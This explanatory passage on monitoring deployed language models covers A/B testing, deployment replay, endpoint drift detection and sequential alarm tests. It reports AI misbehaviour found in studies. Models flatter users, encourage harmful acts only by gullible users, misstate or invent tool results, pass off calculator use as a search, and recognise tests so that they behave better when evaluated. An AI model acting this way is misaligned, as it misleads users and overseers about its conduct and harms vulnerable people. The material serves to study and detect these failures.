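A larger trial would not have helped. Suppose users approve of 80% of the old version's rated answers and 82% of the new version's. With 1,000 ratings of each, the two-point difference has a margin of error of about 3.4 points and could easily be chance. With 100,000 ratings of each, the margin shrinks to about 0.34 points, and the operator can be confident that users prefer the new version. Now suppose the extra approval comes from a rise in the share of sycophantic answers from 5% to 15%. The larger trial still does not measure sycophancy, so it only makes the operator more confident in a bad decision.

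### Coverage of users and coverage of behaviours

An operator can sample every group of users and still have no evidence about an important behaviour. The table below uses invented numbers to show how many answers the operator has graded, or users have rated, for each combination of user group and behaviour.

| User group | Correctness | Disallowed content | User approval | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
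| Students | 600 | 900 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Programmers | 800 | 700 | 25,000 | 0 |
| People seeking personal advice | 500 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Small-business owners | 500 | 600 | 10,000 | 0 |

If these four groups make up the whole intended use, coverage of users is complete for the first three behaviours and zero for sycophancy. In practice, an operator who has not thought of sycophancy could easily miss this gap, because their table would have only three columns, all of them full. OpenAI could have found the missing column in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. The company was researching related issues such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. Its monitoring after release had a similar gap. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign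 influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

Adding a column for sycophancy is not enough if each row covers too broad a group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful. Only users whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them and encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had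 before training. The experiment shows that an operator needs to measure sycophancy separately among vulnerable users. Because the users were simulated and the cues were deliberately planted, it does not show how often such targeting happens in real products.

### Changes to the release process

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to review model behaviour explicitly before every launch. Qualitative evidence of hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems could now block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to its hands-on testers' assessments, add an optional early-testing phase in some cases, announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and include sycophancy evaluations in the release process.

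The promised evaluation appeared in August, with the release of GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on an offline test of sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so this result may partly reflect training on the measure itself, which was a good reason to check real traffic as well. In early A/B tests, the company graded a random sample of answers and found that sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% in answers to free users and 75% in answers to paid users.

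That result is a good argument for A/B tests. They show how real users interact with a model, and they can provide evidence against a release if the operator includes measures where a lower score is better. In the example above, where the share of sycophantic answers rises from 5% to 15%, the formula used for Claude Code gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if the operator grades about 140 answers from each version.

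An A/B test can also run long enough to include delayed effects, and OpenAI promised in its first report to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But later measurements are not always better. Users came back to HH more often, so counting return visits would have favoured it too. Asking users a month later whether they regretted following the chatbot's advice would be more useful.

In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) added evaluation sets for more behaviours, including emotional reliance. But the company was still under commercial pressure, and some users found GPT-5 cold. The same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

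### Replaying real conversations

From late 2025, OpenAI researchers developed a way to test a new model on past conversations. They first called the method production evaluations and later deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the most detailed account. Two of its authors had led the 2024 experiment with simulated users.

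The researchers draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying information. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and have the new model write the next answer. Another model grades that answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad answers is used to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once it is released, the researchers grade real traffic the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

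For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, the results for six of the 20 behaviours were as follows, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
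| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Its observed rate was 21 times the predicted rate, the largest of all the prediction errors. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a much smaller typical error across the GPT-5 models studied, with a median factor of 1.5.

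The table uses forecasts that were revised after release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March, improved their method, and registered the revised set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Overall, the revised forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. That assumption cannot predict a change, though, and replay gave the closer estimate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

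To find the source of the errors, the researchers also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The users and the model were the same, so any gap between the replay and real traffic must come from the replay setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors. The researchers have since fixed a difference between the replay software and ChatGPT's software, which they suspect was the cause.

It is unclear whether replay would have stopped the GPT-4o update. Replay supplies realistic conversations, but people still have to choose which behaviours to grade, and sycophancy is not among the 20 behaviours. The two closest to it are emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions. For both, the forecast was slightly below the old model's rate, but the real rate rose.

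The researchers also search the replayed answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, which could help to find behaviours that existing checks do not measure. They found that this search would have revealed calculator hacking before it first appeared in GPT-5.1. This is only one success, found in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common. The method cannot measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

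The sample also excludes ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers using the API, people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and any conversation with an attached file.

### When models recognise a test

Realistic prompts also matter because a model that can detect a test may behave better during it than in service, and the release evidence then describes only its behaviour under test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

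Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from tests or ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of conversations from several conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

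A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and may not change its behaviour if it does. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for thoughts about how its work would be checked or scored. They found such thoughts in 62% of conversations from tests for scheming and 76% from tests for cheating on tasks, but in only 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones. OpenAI does not list test recognition among the causes of the GPT-4o failure. The A/B test used real conversations, so there was no artificial test to recognise.

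Outsiders cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The errors were much larger for behaviours tied to tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat's older, mostly short chats. Sheahan and Carroll could measure these errors only because they work at OpenAI and could compare the forecasts with its private traffic.

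## Hourly tests of 189 model endpoints from outside

A customer or outside auditor can usually access only an *endpoint*, not the model itself or other users' conversations. An endpoint is an address where a program sends a request naming a model and gets text back. The provider can change what runs behind that address without changing the model's name. Unless the provider announces the change, the kitchen shop can find out only by sending requests and comparing the answers with earlier ones.

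### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early comparison used two versions with different names. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying 500 prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

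A critical reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that OpenAI had changed the model's behaviour, but that there was no evidence of lost capability.

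In their revised paper, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two findings can be reconciled because the tests used different composites. The critics left out numbers with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about four in five composites of that size are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could identify many of those as composite without hard arithmetic. The June version called nearly every number composite and ignored the instruction to reason step by step; its replies averaged four characters.

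The programming result can also be read in two ways. On 50 easy problems, the share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, which stopped it from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June share rose to 70%, compared with 52% in March. The code had improved, but a product that ran each reply directly would have broken. The critics accept that a change in behaviour can do as much damage as a loss of capability to someone who has built a product on a model.

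Chen and colleagues also measured how much the answers varied when nothing had changed. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June, while answers from repeated runs of the same version differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

None of these changes was silent. *Test Before You Deploy* cites the fall from 52% to 10% as a change without a new version, but developers could choose either snapshot by name. *ChatLog* (2023) comes closer to showing a silent change because it tracked ChatGPT monthly. ChatGPT's score on a reading-comprehension test dropped from 58% in March to 48% in April, and across all the tests the notable changes came between March and April and between June and July. These changes suggest updates, though monthly tests can't date them well. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, but complained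 that the platform changed "in completely undocumented and mysterious ways every few months".

### One token an hour

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector cheap enough to run every hour. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A *log probability* is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities, so 0.5 becomes −0.69 and 0.01 becomes −4.61. Some providers return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the text.

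These numbers carry far more information than the text. Suppose an update lowers the probability of a certain first token from 50% to 45%. By the formula used for Claude Code, detecting the change from the tokens alone would take about 1,560 replies before the update and as many after it. An observer can read the change almost directly from the log probability, which falls from −0.69 to −0.80. The values fluctuate a little between identical requests because the type of machine and the other requests being processed at the same time affect the arithmetic.

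Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in return and record the log probabilities. They do this N times in each of two periods. If a token is missing from one of the lists, they give it the lowest value in that list. The test statistic is the average distance between the two periods:

S = (1/n) × Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|,

where n is the number of different tokens seen, and ā_i and b̄_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second period. If three tokens average −0.70, −1.60 and −2.40 in the first period and −0.80, −1.45 and −2.75 in the second, the distances are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.35, and S is 0.20.

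To judge whether 0.20 is large, they use a *permutation test*. With ten replies from each period, a program repeatedly splits all 20 at random into two groups of ten and recomputes S each time. If only 4 of 1,000 splits give a value of 0.20 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and a tester who accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% concludes that something has changed.

A 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for constant monitoring. Testing 189 endpoints every hour would produce about 227 false alarms a day. Sequential tests address this problem directly. Chauvin and colleagues instead used a much stricter rule. Each hour they compared two adjacent windows of 24 samples, and they raised an alarm only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This rule would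 have missed the shift of 0.20 in the example. They had no confirmed changes to calibrate the rule against, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of models with known alterations. They took five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each by training the model a little further, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise. The smallest alteration was one training step on one conversation.

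They compared log-probability tracking with two methods that need only text. One asks 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and compares accuracy on each question. The other is *model equality testing*, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed to find out which model an API is serving. It collects longer answers, here 50 tokens for each of 25 prompts, and tests whether answers from different sources resemble each other less than answers from the same source do. The statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

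E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are answers from one source, y and y′ are answers from the other, and k measures similarity by comparing two texts position by position. If the sources are the same, the terms cancel.

The AUC in the table is the probability that a method scores a comparison between a model and an altered variant higher than a comparison between the model and itself. Guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUC of 1.

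| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per endpoint and year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, with one round of requests an hour, a year of tracking 189 endpoints would cost about $26, compared with about $27,600 for model equality testing and $62,700 for the algebra questions.

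The saving is clearer than the gain in accuracy. The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap widely, so the overall scores alone don't establish that tracking is the better detector. Its advantage is largest for very small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, compared with 6% for the algebra questions and 50% for model equality testing. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that alters a model very slightly. Chauvin and colleagues mixed in other traffic to imitate a busy service, but they ran everything on one type of hardware. This favours tracking, because log probabilities are noisier when a provider uses several types.

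### The field study

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025. They did not track every endpoint the whole time, and their combined observation time was 42.8 years. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 at Fireworks to zero at three providers, including OpenAI, whose 19 endpoints they monitored for a combined 6.9 years. Two of the 37 changes also appeared on the paid version of the same endpoint, so there were probably closer to 35 separate events.

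All but three of the changes affected models with public weights, which a customer might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download and check them. But a customer can't tell from the download which copy a provider is running, at what numerical precision or with what software.

No provider confirmed a change. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

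An alarm does not identify its cause, because new weights, a different graphics processor and an edited system prompt can all change the log probabilities. In one case at the provider Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts numbers into text. S also has no known relation to performance in use. If it jumped to 1.5 on the shop's endpoint, accuracy on questions about returns might have fallen to 80%, risen to 95% or stayed at 92%. The letter "x" does not test any of the shop's release thresholds, which concern returns, hazard reports and leaked addresses.

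A model can also change without the monitor detecting it. For example, a provider could make a model's answers shorter without affecting the first token. Faults that affect only some requests are also easy to miss. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, an observer who sends one request an hour has only about an 18% chance of encountering it in a day, and a single odd reply would barely change the average.

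### Interfaces that hide log probabilities

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and 164 of the 710 that answered (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also restrict requests that monitoring uses. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own API. A provider trying to hide changes could recognise the monitoring requests and return stored values, though customers might notice inconsistencies elsewhere.

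An outsider without log probabilities has to test a model through its text output. A business that depends on one model can afford $146 or $332 a year, but an auditor who wants to monitor hundreds may not be able to pay that for each one. DailyBench, a volunteer project, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### One model name, tested twice

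Outsiders can also use a model's text output to test the behaviour that matters, which can change dramatically. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests of the model name gpt-5-chat-latest. According to OpenAI's documentation, this name points to the GPT-5 snapshot that ChatGPT currently uses, so customers know that the model behind it can change, but not when or how.

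The first test came from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark, in mid-August 2025. Kirgis and colleagues repeated 14 of its 30 opening prompts in early October. Each prompt started a 20-turn conversation in which another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who, for example, was drawn to a conspiracy theory or showed early signs of mania. GPT-5 graded the answers in both tests for harmful behaviour, such as flattery, escalation and reinforcing delusions, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help.

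In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one, but by October the balance had reversed. Human graders also found more helpful than harmful behaviour in the October conversations, with average scores per answer of 5.05 for helpful and 1.95 for harmful behaviour. By then, an auditor's warning based on the August result would have described a model that people could no longer reach under that name.

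Different teams ran the two tests, which might explain some of the gap. But GPT-4o scored about the same in both tests, each time through the API, so a difference in procedure is a less likely cause. Kirgis and colleagues did not repeat the GPT-5 test within the same week, so the ordinary variation between runs is unknown. Two tests are also too few to show whether the change came in one step or several.

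Even frequent API tests might not show how a model behaves in ChatGPT. GPT-4o's average score for harmful behaviour was 12.7 through the API and 7.4 in the chat product, although OpenAI presents the two as closely matched. Research assistants tested the chat product by copying every message by hand, which would be impractical to do hourly.

### A test with a stated resolution

Kirgis and colleagues saw a reversal so large that it needed little statistical analysis. To detect smaller differences, a tester needs to know how much two results can differ by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this before looking for change. The test has 30 questions about self-interest (whether a model declines resources or influence beyond what its task needs) and 30 about accepting human oversight, each in six wordings, as well as 35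 harmful requests. Another language model labels the answers.

Kaplan first ran a *null test*, in which the same model answers every question twice and the difference should be zero. Across 40 model configurations, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers and little from the labelling, so adding questions would improve the test more than using a better grader.

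The *minimum detectable drift* is the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, and it equals 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, it ranged from about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a model could become noticeably more likely to help with crimes without the test detecting it. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. When Kaplan finds no change, he also reports how large a change the test could have missed.

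He then deliberately caused drift by fine-tuning a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The table shows how many percentage points the model's rate of acceptable answers on self-interest fell as the harmful share rose, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
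| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model scored 75%, and the test found no change and ruled out any larger than 3 points either way. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. Each result applies to its own setting, so a customer who tests a model with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money has no evidence about the system in use. Averages can also hide drift. In an earlier, broader trial, the average score across seven traits barely moved, while self-interest fell by about 18 points.

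Kaplan tested only two small open models and didn't test any updates by a provider. In his tests, the same unmodified model gave readings up to 3 points apart on different server instances, which is as large as the smallest drift the test can detect. This makes the method harder to apply to a hosted service, because a customer can't choose which server answers.

### From an alarm to a full evaluation

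Log-probability tracking detects tiny changes but doesn't show whether they matter. Behavioural tests do, but they are too expensive to run every hour, so Chauvin and colleagues propose running them when tracking detects a change. At the average rate in their field study, the shop would get roughly one alarm a year. It could repeat its 500 questions, 100 hazard reports and 1,000 attempts to extract an address after each alarm, and continue its monthly grading to catch faults that tracking misses.

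*Test Before You Deploy* describes how to organise the second stage. The customer writes down in advance what the application requires, groups the tests by risk and sets a separate limit for each group. A coding assistant might need to pass 95% of database tests and produce valid formatting every time, with no security violations. If any group falls short, the customer changes the prompt or switches to a fallback, even if the average is good. The researchers based this proposal on a small trial, in which they ran 25 prompts by hand three to five times. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed a security check the next. The researchers suspect a silent change, but answers to the same prompt also varied between runs, so a single failure is weak evidence of one.

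The shop can calculate the smallest drift its test can detect in the same way as Kaplan. With 500 questions before and after an alarm and accuracy near 92%, that drift is about 4.8 points if the shop treats the two sets of answers as independent. The comparison would probably miss a fall from 92% to 89%, even though this would put accuracy below the shop's 90% threshold. Comparing the answers question by question would help, but only if the shop has kept the old ones. Once a provider has replaced the model behind a fixed name, the shop can no longer query the earlier version, so it has to collect and store its baseline before any alarm goes off, including a repeat run to measure ordinary variation.

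## Sequential tests: raising an alarm from a live stream

A monthly review can leave a fault undetected for weeks, so the kitchen shop would rather check its graded answers every day. If it runs a significance test each evening and investigates whenever the p-value is below 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in thirty days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%, assuming the daily samples are independent and nothing has changed.

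Pooling each day's answers into one growing sample makes false alarms accumulate more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data, but an operator who keeps testing long enough is still practically certain to get one. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated yes-or-no data with a constant true rate of 60% and recomputed an ordinary lower confidence bound as the sample grew to 1,000. At any single sample size, the bound was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended. The share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried a common industry practice, repeating a rolling-window test with every new observation. The test raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

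The shop could divide its 5% among the tests, which statisticians call a *Bonferroni correction*. Thirty tests would get about 0.17% each. This keeps the total at or below 5%, but it doesn't account for the overlap between tests on a growing sample, so it makes them less sensitive than necessary. It also requires a schedule, and if the monitoring has no end date, each test must get a smaller share than the one before.

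### CUSUM

Factory inspectors had a similar problem, and the best-known solution goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total C. After each case, the operator updates it to

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + ℓ_t),

where ℓ_t is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the new result if the failure rate has risen, divided by its probability if the rate is still acceptable. Failures add to the total and successes subtract from it, but it never falls below zero. The operator raises an alarm when it passes a set limit.

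Because a CUSUM cannot fall below zero, a long good record does not delay its response to a new fault. A CUSUM that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so operators choose the alarm limit by the *average run length*, the average number of cases before a false alarm.

### A bet against the acceptable failure rate

An anytime-valid test can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Suppose the shop accepts that 2% of answers promise a refund its policy does not allow, and it wants to detect a rise to 5%. Imagine a gambler who starts with one euro and bets, before each graded answer, that the failure rate is higher than the shop accepts. After a failure, her money is multiplied by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5. After a success, it is multiplied by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.969. If the true rate is 2%, the average factor is

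0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × (0.95/0.98) = 1,

so she cannot expect to profit. If the true rate is lower, she should expect to lose. A large gain is therefore evidence that the rate is above 2%.

*Ville's inequality* states how strong that evidence is. If M_t is the gambler's money after t cases and the failure rate is acceptable, then

Pr(M_t ≥ c for some t) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose she stops as soon as she has 20 euros. Her expected money is still no more than the one euro she started with. If her probability of reaching 20 euros were above 1/20, her expected money would be above one euro, so that probability is at most 1/20. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however often the shop checks the score and whenever it decides to stop.

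One failure cancels about 29 successes. If the true rate is 5%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.05 × ln 2.5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.98) ≈ 0.0163

per case. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.00, so the alarm takes roughly 184 graded cases. These would contain about nine failures, compared with fewer than four at a rate of 2%. Individual runs vary widely around this figure. With 400 graded answers a month, the shop would wait about two weeks.

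The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates and for the higher limit the shop would need if it watched forty slices.

| True failure rate | Cases until alarm at 20 | Cases until alarm at 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Nearly half of runs never reach it | About three quarters never reach it |
| 4% | 440 | 982 |
| 5% | 184 | 411 |
| 10% | 47 | 105 |

Large faults are therefore much quicker to detect than small ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives a similar relation for a related method, in which the expected delay depends inversely on the increase in average loss.

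The row for 3% shows a weakness of this bet. A 3% rate violates the shop's limit, but the score tends to shrink at any true rate below about 3.3% because the gambler bet on 5%. If she bet on 3% instead, she would need about 1,350 cases to detect a rise to 3%. Software can adjust the bet as results come in, and the guarantee still holds as long as each bet depends only on earlier results.

A different problem is that a long good record delays a later alarm. At a true rate of 2%, the score typically shrinks by about 1.2% per case and is close to zero after 1,000 cases. If the rate then rises to 5%, the score first has to recover, and the alarm takes about 930 cases. To avoid this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. In this example, that amounts to CUSUM. With a limit that guarantees an average run length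 of at least 2,000 cases, the shop would detect the same rise after about 467 cases.

### Forty slices

If the shop watches forty slices and wants a total false-alarm rate of 5%, the Bonferroni correction allows each slice a rate of 0.125%, which raises the limit from 20 to 800. At a true rate of 5%, the expected delay rises from 184 cases to 411. A limit forty times as high takes only 2.2 times as long to reach, because the score grows by multiplication.

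Grading is the larger burden, since each slice needs its own 411 cases. If the shop grades 1,000 answers a month and spreads them evenly, each slice gets 25, and an alarm takes more than 16 months. Pooling the slices would not help, because if the failure rate rises from 2% to 5% in one of forty equal slices, the overall rate rises only to 2.075%. Li simulated a loss of quality in one topic. A pooled monitor never detected it at any of three grading budgets, while a monitor that kept the topics separate did.

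Li also tried grading a larger share of a slice's answers as the slice's score rose, to focus the grading budget where trouble seemed to be developing. This is allowed because the share depends only on earlier results. The method cost 21% to 28% as much as having a strong model grade every answer but detected faults more slowly. On the faintest drift, it did no better than a fixed budget of the same size.

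### Podkopaev and Ramdas: how much worse is too much

Like Dolin and colleagues, Podkopaev and Ramdas separate harm from mere change in the data. They call a shift harmful if it raises a model's average loss, such as its error rate, by more than a tolerance ε.

Before release, the operator computes an upper bound U on the error rate from labelled cases. After release, the operator recomputes a lower bound L_t on the live error rate with each new batch and raises an alarm when

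L_t > U + ε.

The lower bound comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with, say, a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. An ordinary 95% interval gives that assurance only for a single sample size chosen in advance. The false-alarm rate is at most the chance that U is wrong plus the chance that L_t is ever wrong. The version for gradual drift requires the loss to have a fixed range and the cases to be independent, but the drift can take any form.

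The drawback is a wide margin. In one simulation with 1,000 labelled cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the live lower bound, L_t, had to exceed the measured rate by about 7.5 points to raise the alarm. The operator can also compare L_t with a fixed limit, which suits a release standard like the shop's better than a comparison with past performance.

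Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the method on a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits. They tolerated a rise of 10 points in the error rate and ran each condition 50 times. Clean images caused no apparent drop in performance. Of three alterations (motion blur, zigzag lines and small displacements of the digit), only the displacements were consistently harmful, although they look the mildest to a person. In a second experiment, they added fog to photographs. The model gave a set of possible labels that was supposed to contain the right one 90% of the time. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently reduced that rate by more than the tolerated 5 points. Both experiments used artificial alterations, and both had the correct labels immediately, which few live products do.

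If performance drifts, the test checks the *running risk*, the average loss since monitoring began. Like a long window, this average dilutes a recent fault. If an assistant fails on 1% of its first 10,000 answers and 5% after that, even a perfect monitor with a 2% limit on running risk would not raise an alarm for another 3,333 answers.

### WATCH: correcting for a change in the inputs

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called a conformal test martingale, which tracks how each new model error ranks against earlier ones. When the correct answer to a new case arrives, a program measures the model's error and calculates what share of earlier errors were larger. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A gambler bets that the shares will not be spread evenly, and Ville's inequality again limits false alarms.

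In its plain form, it responds to any change, harmful or not. Podkopaev and Ramdas had already criticised it for this. In their simulations, its score behaved much the same under slow drift whether the drift was harmful or harmless.

Prinster and colleagues correct for changes in the inputs by weighting earlier cases. In their example, a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in a hospital whose patients become younger. A program estimates how much more or less common each kind of patient has become and weights the earlier cases accordingly. If these weights account for the change, the new errors look ordinary and the main monitor raises no alarm. A second monitor checks only the inputs. If only this second monitor raises an alarm, the shift is harmless. If both do, the inputs have changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the main monitor does, the likely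 cause is concept drift.

In one test on medical spending data, the mix of people changed after 500 cases, but the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. Averaged over 200 runs, the plain method raised needless alarms and the weighted method did not. In another test, where Prinster and colleagues brightened photographs, the plain method raised an alarm even at the mildest level of brightening, while the weighted method did so only at the strongest. They ran this test only five times.

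They also measured how many cases each method took to detect harmful concept drift, with the false-alarm rate set at 1%.

| Data | Prinster and colleagues | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

When they instead set an average run length of 20,000 cases, the gap nearly closed on the first two datasets (102 cases against 111, and 156 against 154) but remained clear on the third (143 against 193). The plain method was as fast as the weighted one, so the weights reduce needless alarms without speeding up detection.

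The two methods also test different claims. Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm means that the error rate is higher than before, with the tolerance here set to zero. A WATCH alarm means that the errors have changed in a way the weights do not explain, which can happen when the prediction intervals have only become wider than necessary. For a shop that has promised a failure rate below 2%, Podkopaev and Ramdas's slower alarm tests something closer to that promise.

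The first four versions of the WATCH paper left out an assumption that its guarantee needs, namely that the next case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. In a later revision, Prinster and colleagues gave a counterexample in which a gambler could expect a profit of 8.3% on a bet even though nothing had changed. They report that their experiments are unaffected. The working version also reuses the same earlier cases for every comparison, so its guarantee holds only if there are enough of them to represent the true spread of errors. A poor estimate of the weights can also cause an alarm. On one artificial dataset, a simple estimator caused one, while a neural network adapted to the shift.

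### What changes with language models

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested models that make one prediction per case, as did Prinster and colleagues. Xie, in a short discussion without experiments, argues that language models need a different unit of analysis. Each interaction consists of a prompt, a response and any feedback, and it influences later prompts. For example, a customer who gets a wrong answer may ask again, and the assistant may then build on its mistake.

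This can invalidate the bet described above, which requires that each graded answer has at most a 2% chance of failing, *given everything that came before*. Suppose every conversation has four answers, which are all wrong in 2% of conversations and all right in the rest. The overall failure rate is 2%, which the shop accepts. But a single bad conversation multiplies the score by 2.5⁴, or about 39, and can trigger the alarm by itself. The shop can avoid this by grading one randomly chosen answer per conversation or by grading the conversation as a whole. The second option is closer to Xie's proposal to judge the result of an interaction, such as a recommendation or a series of actions.

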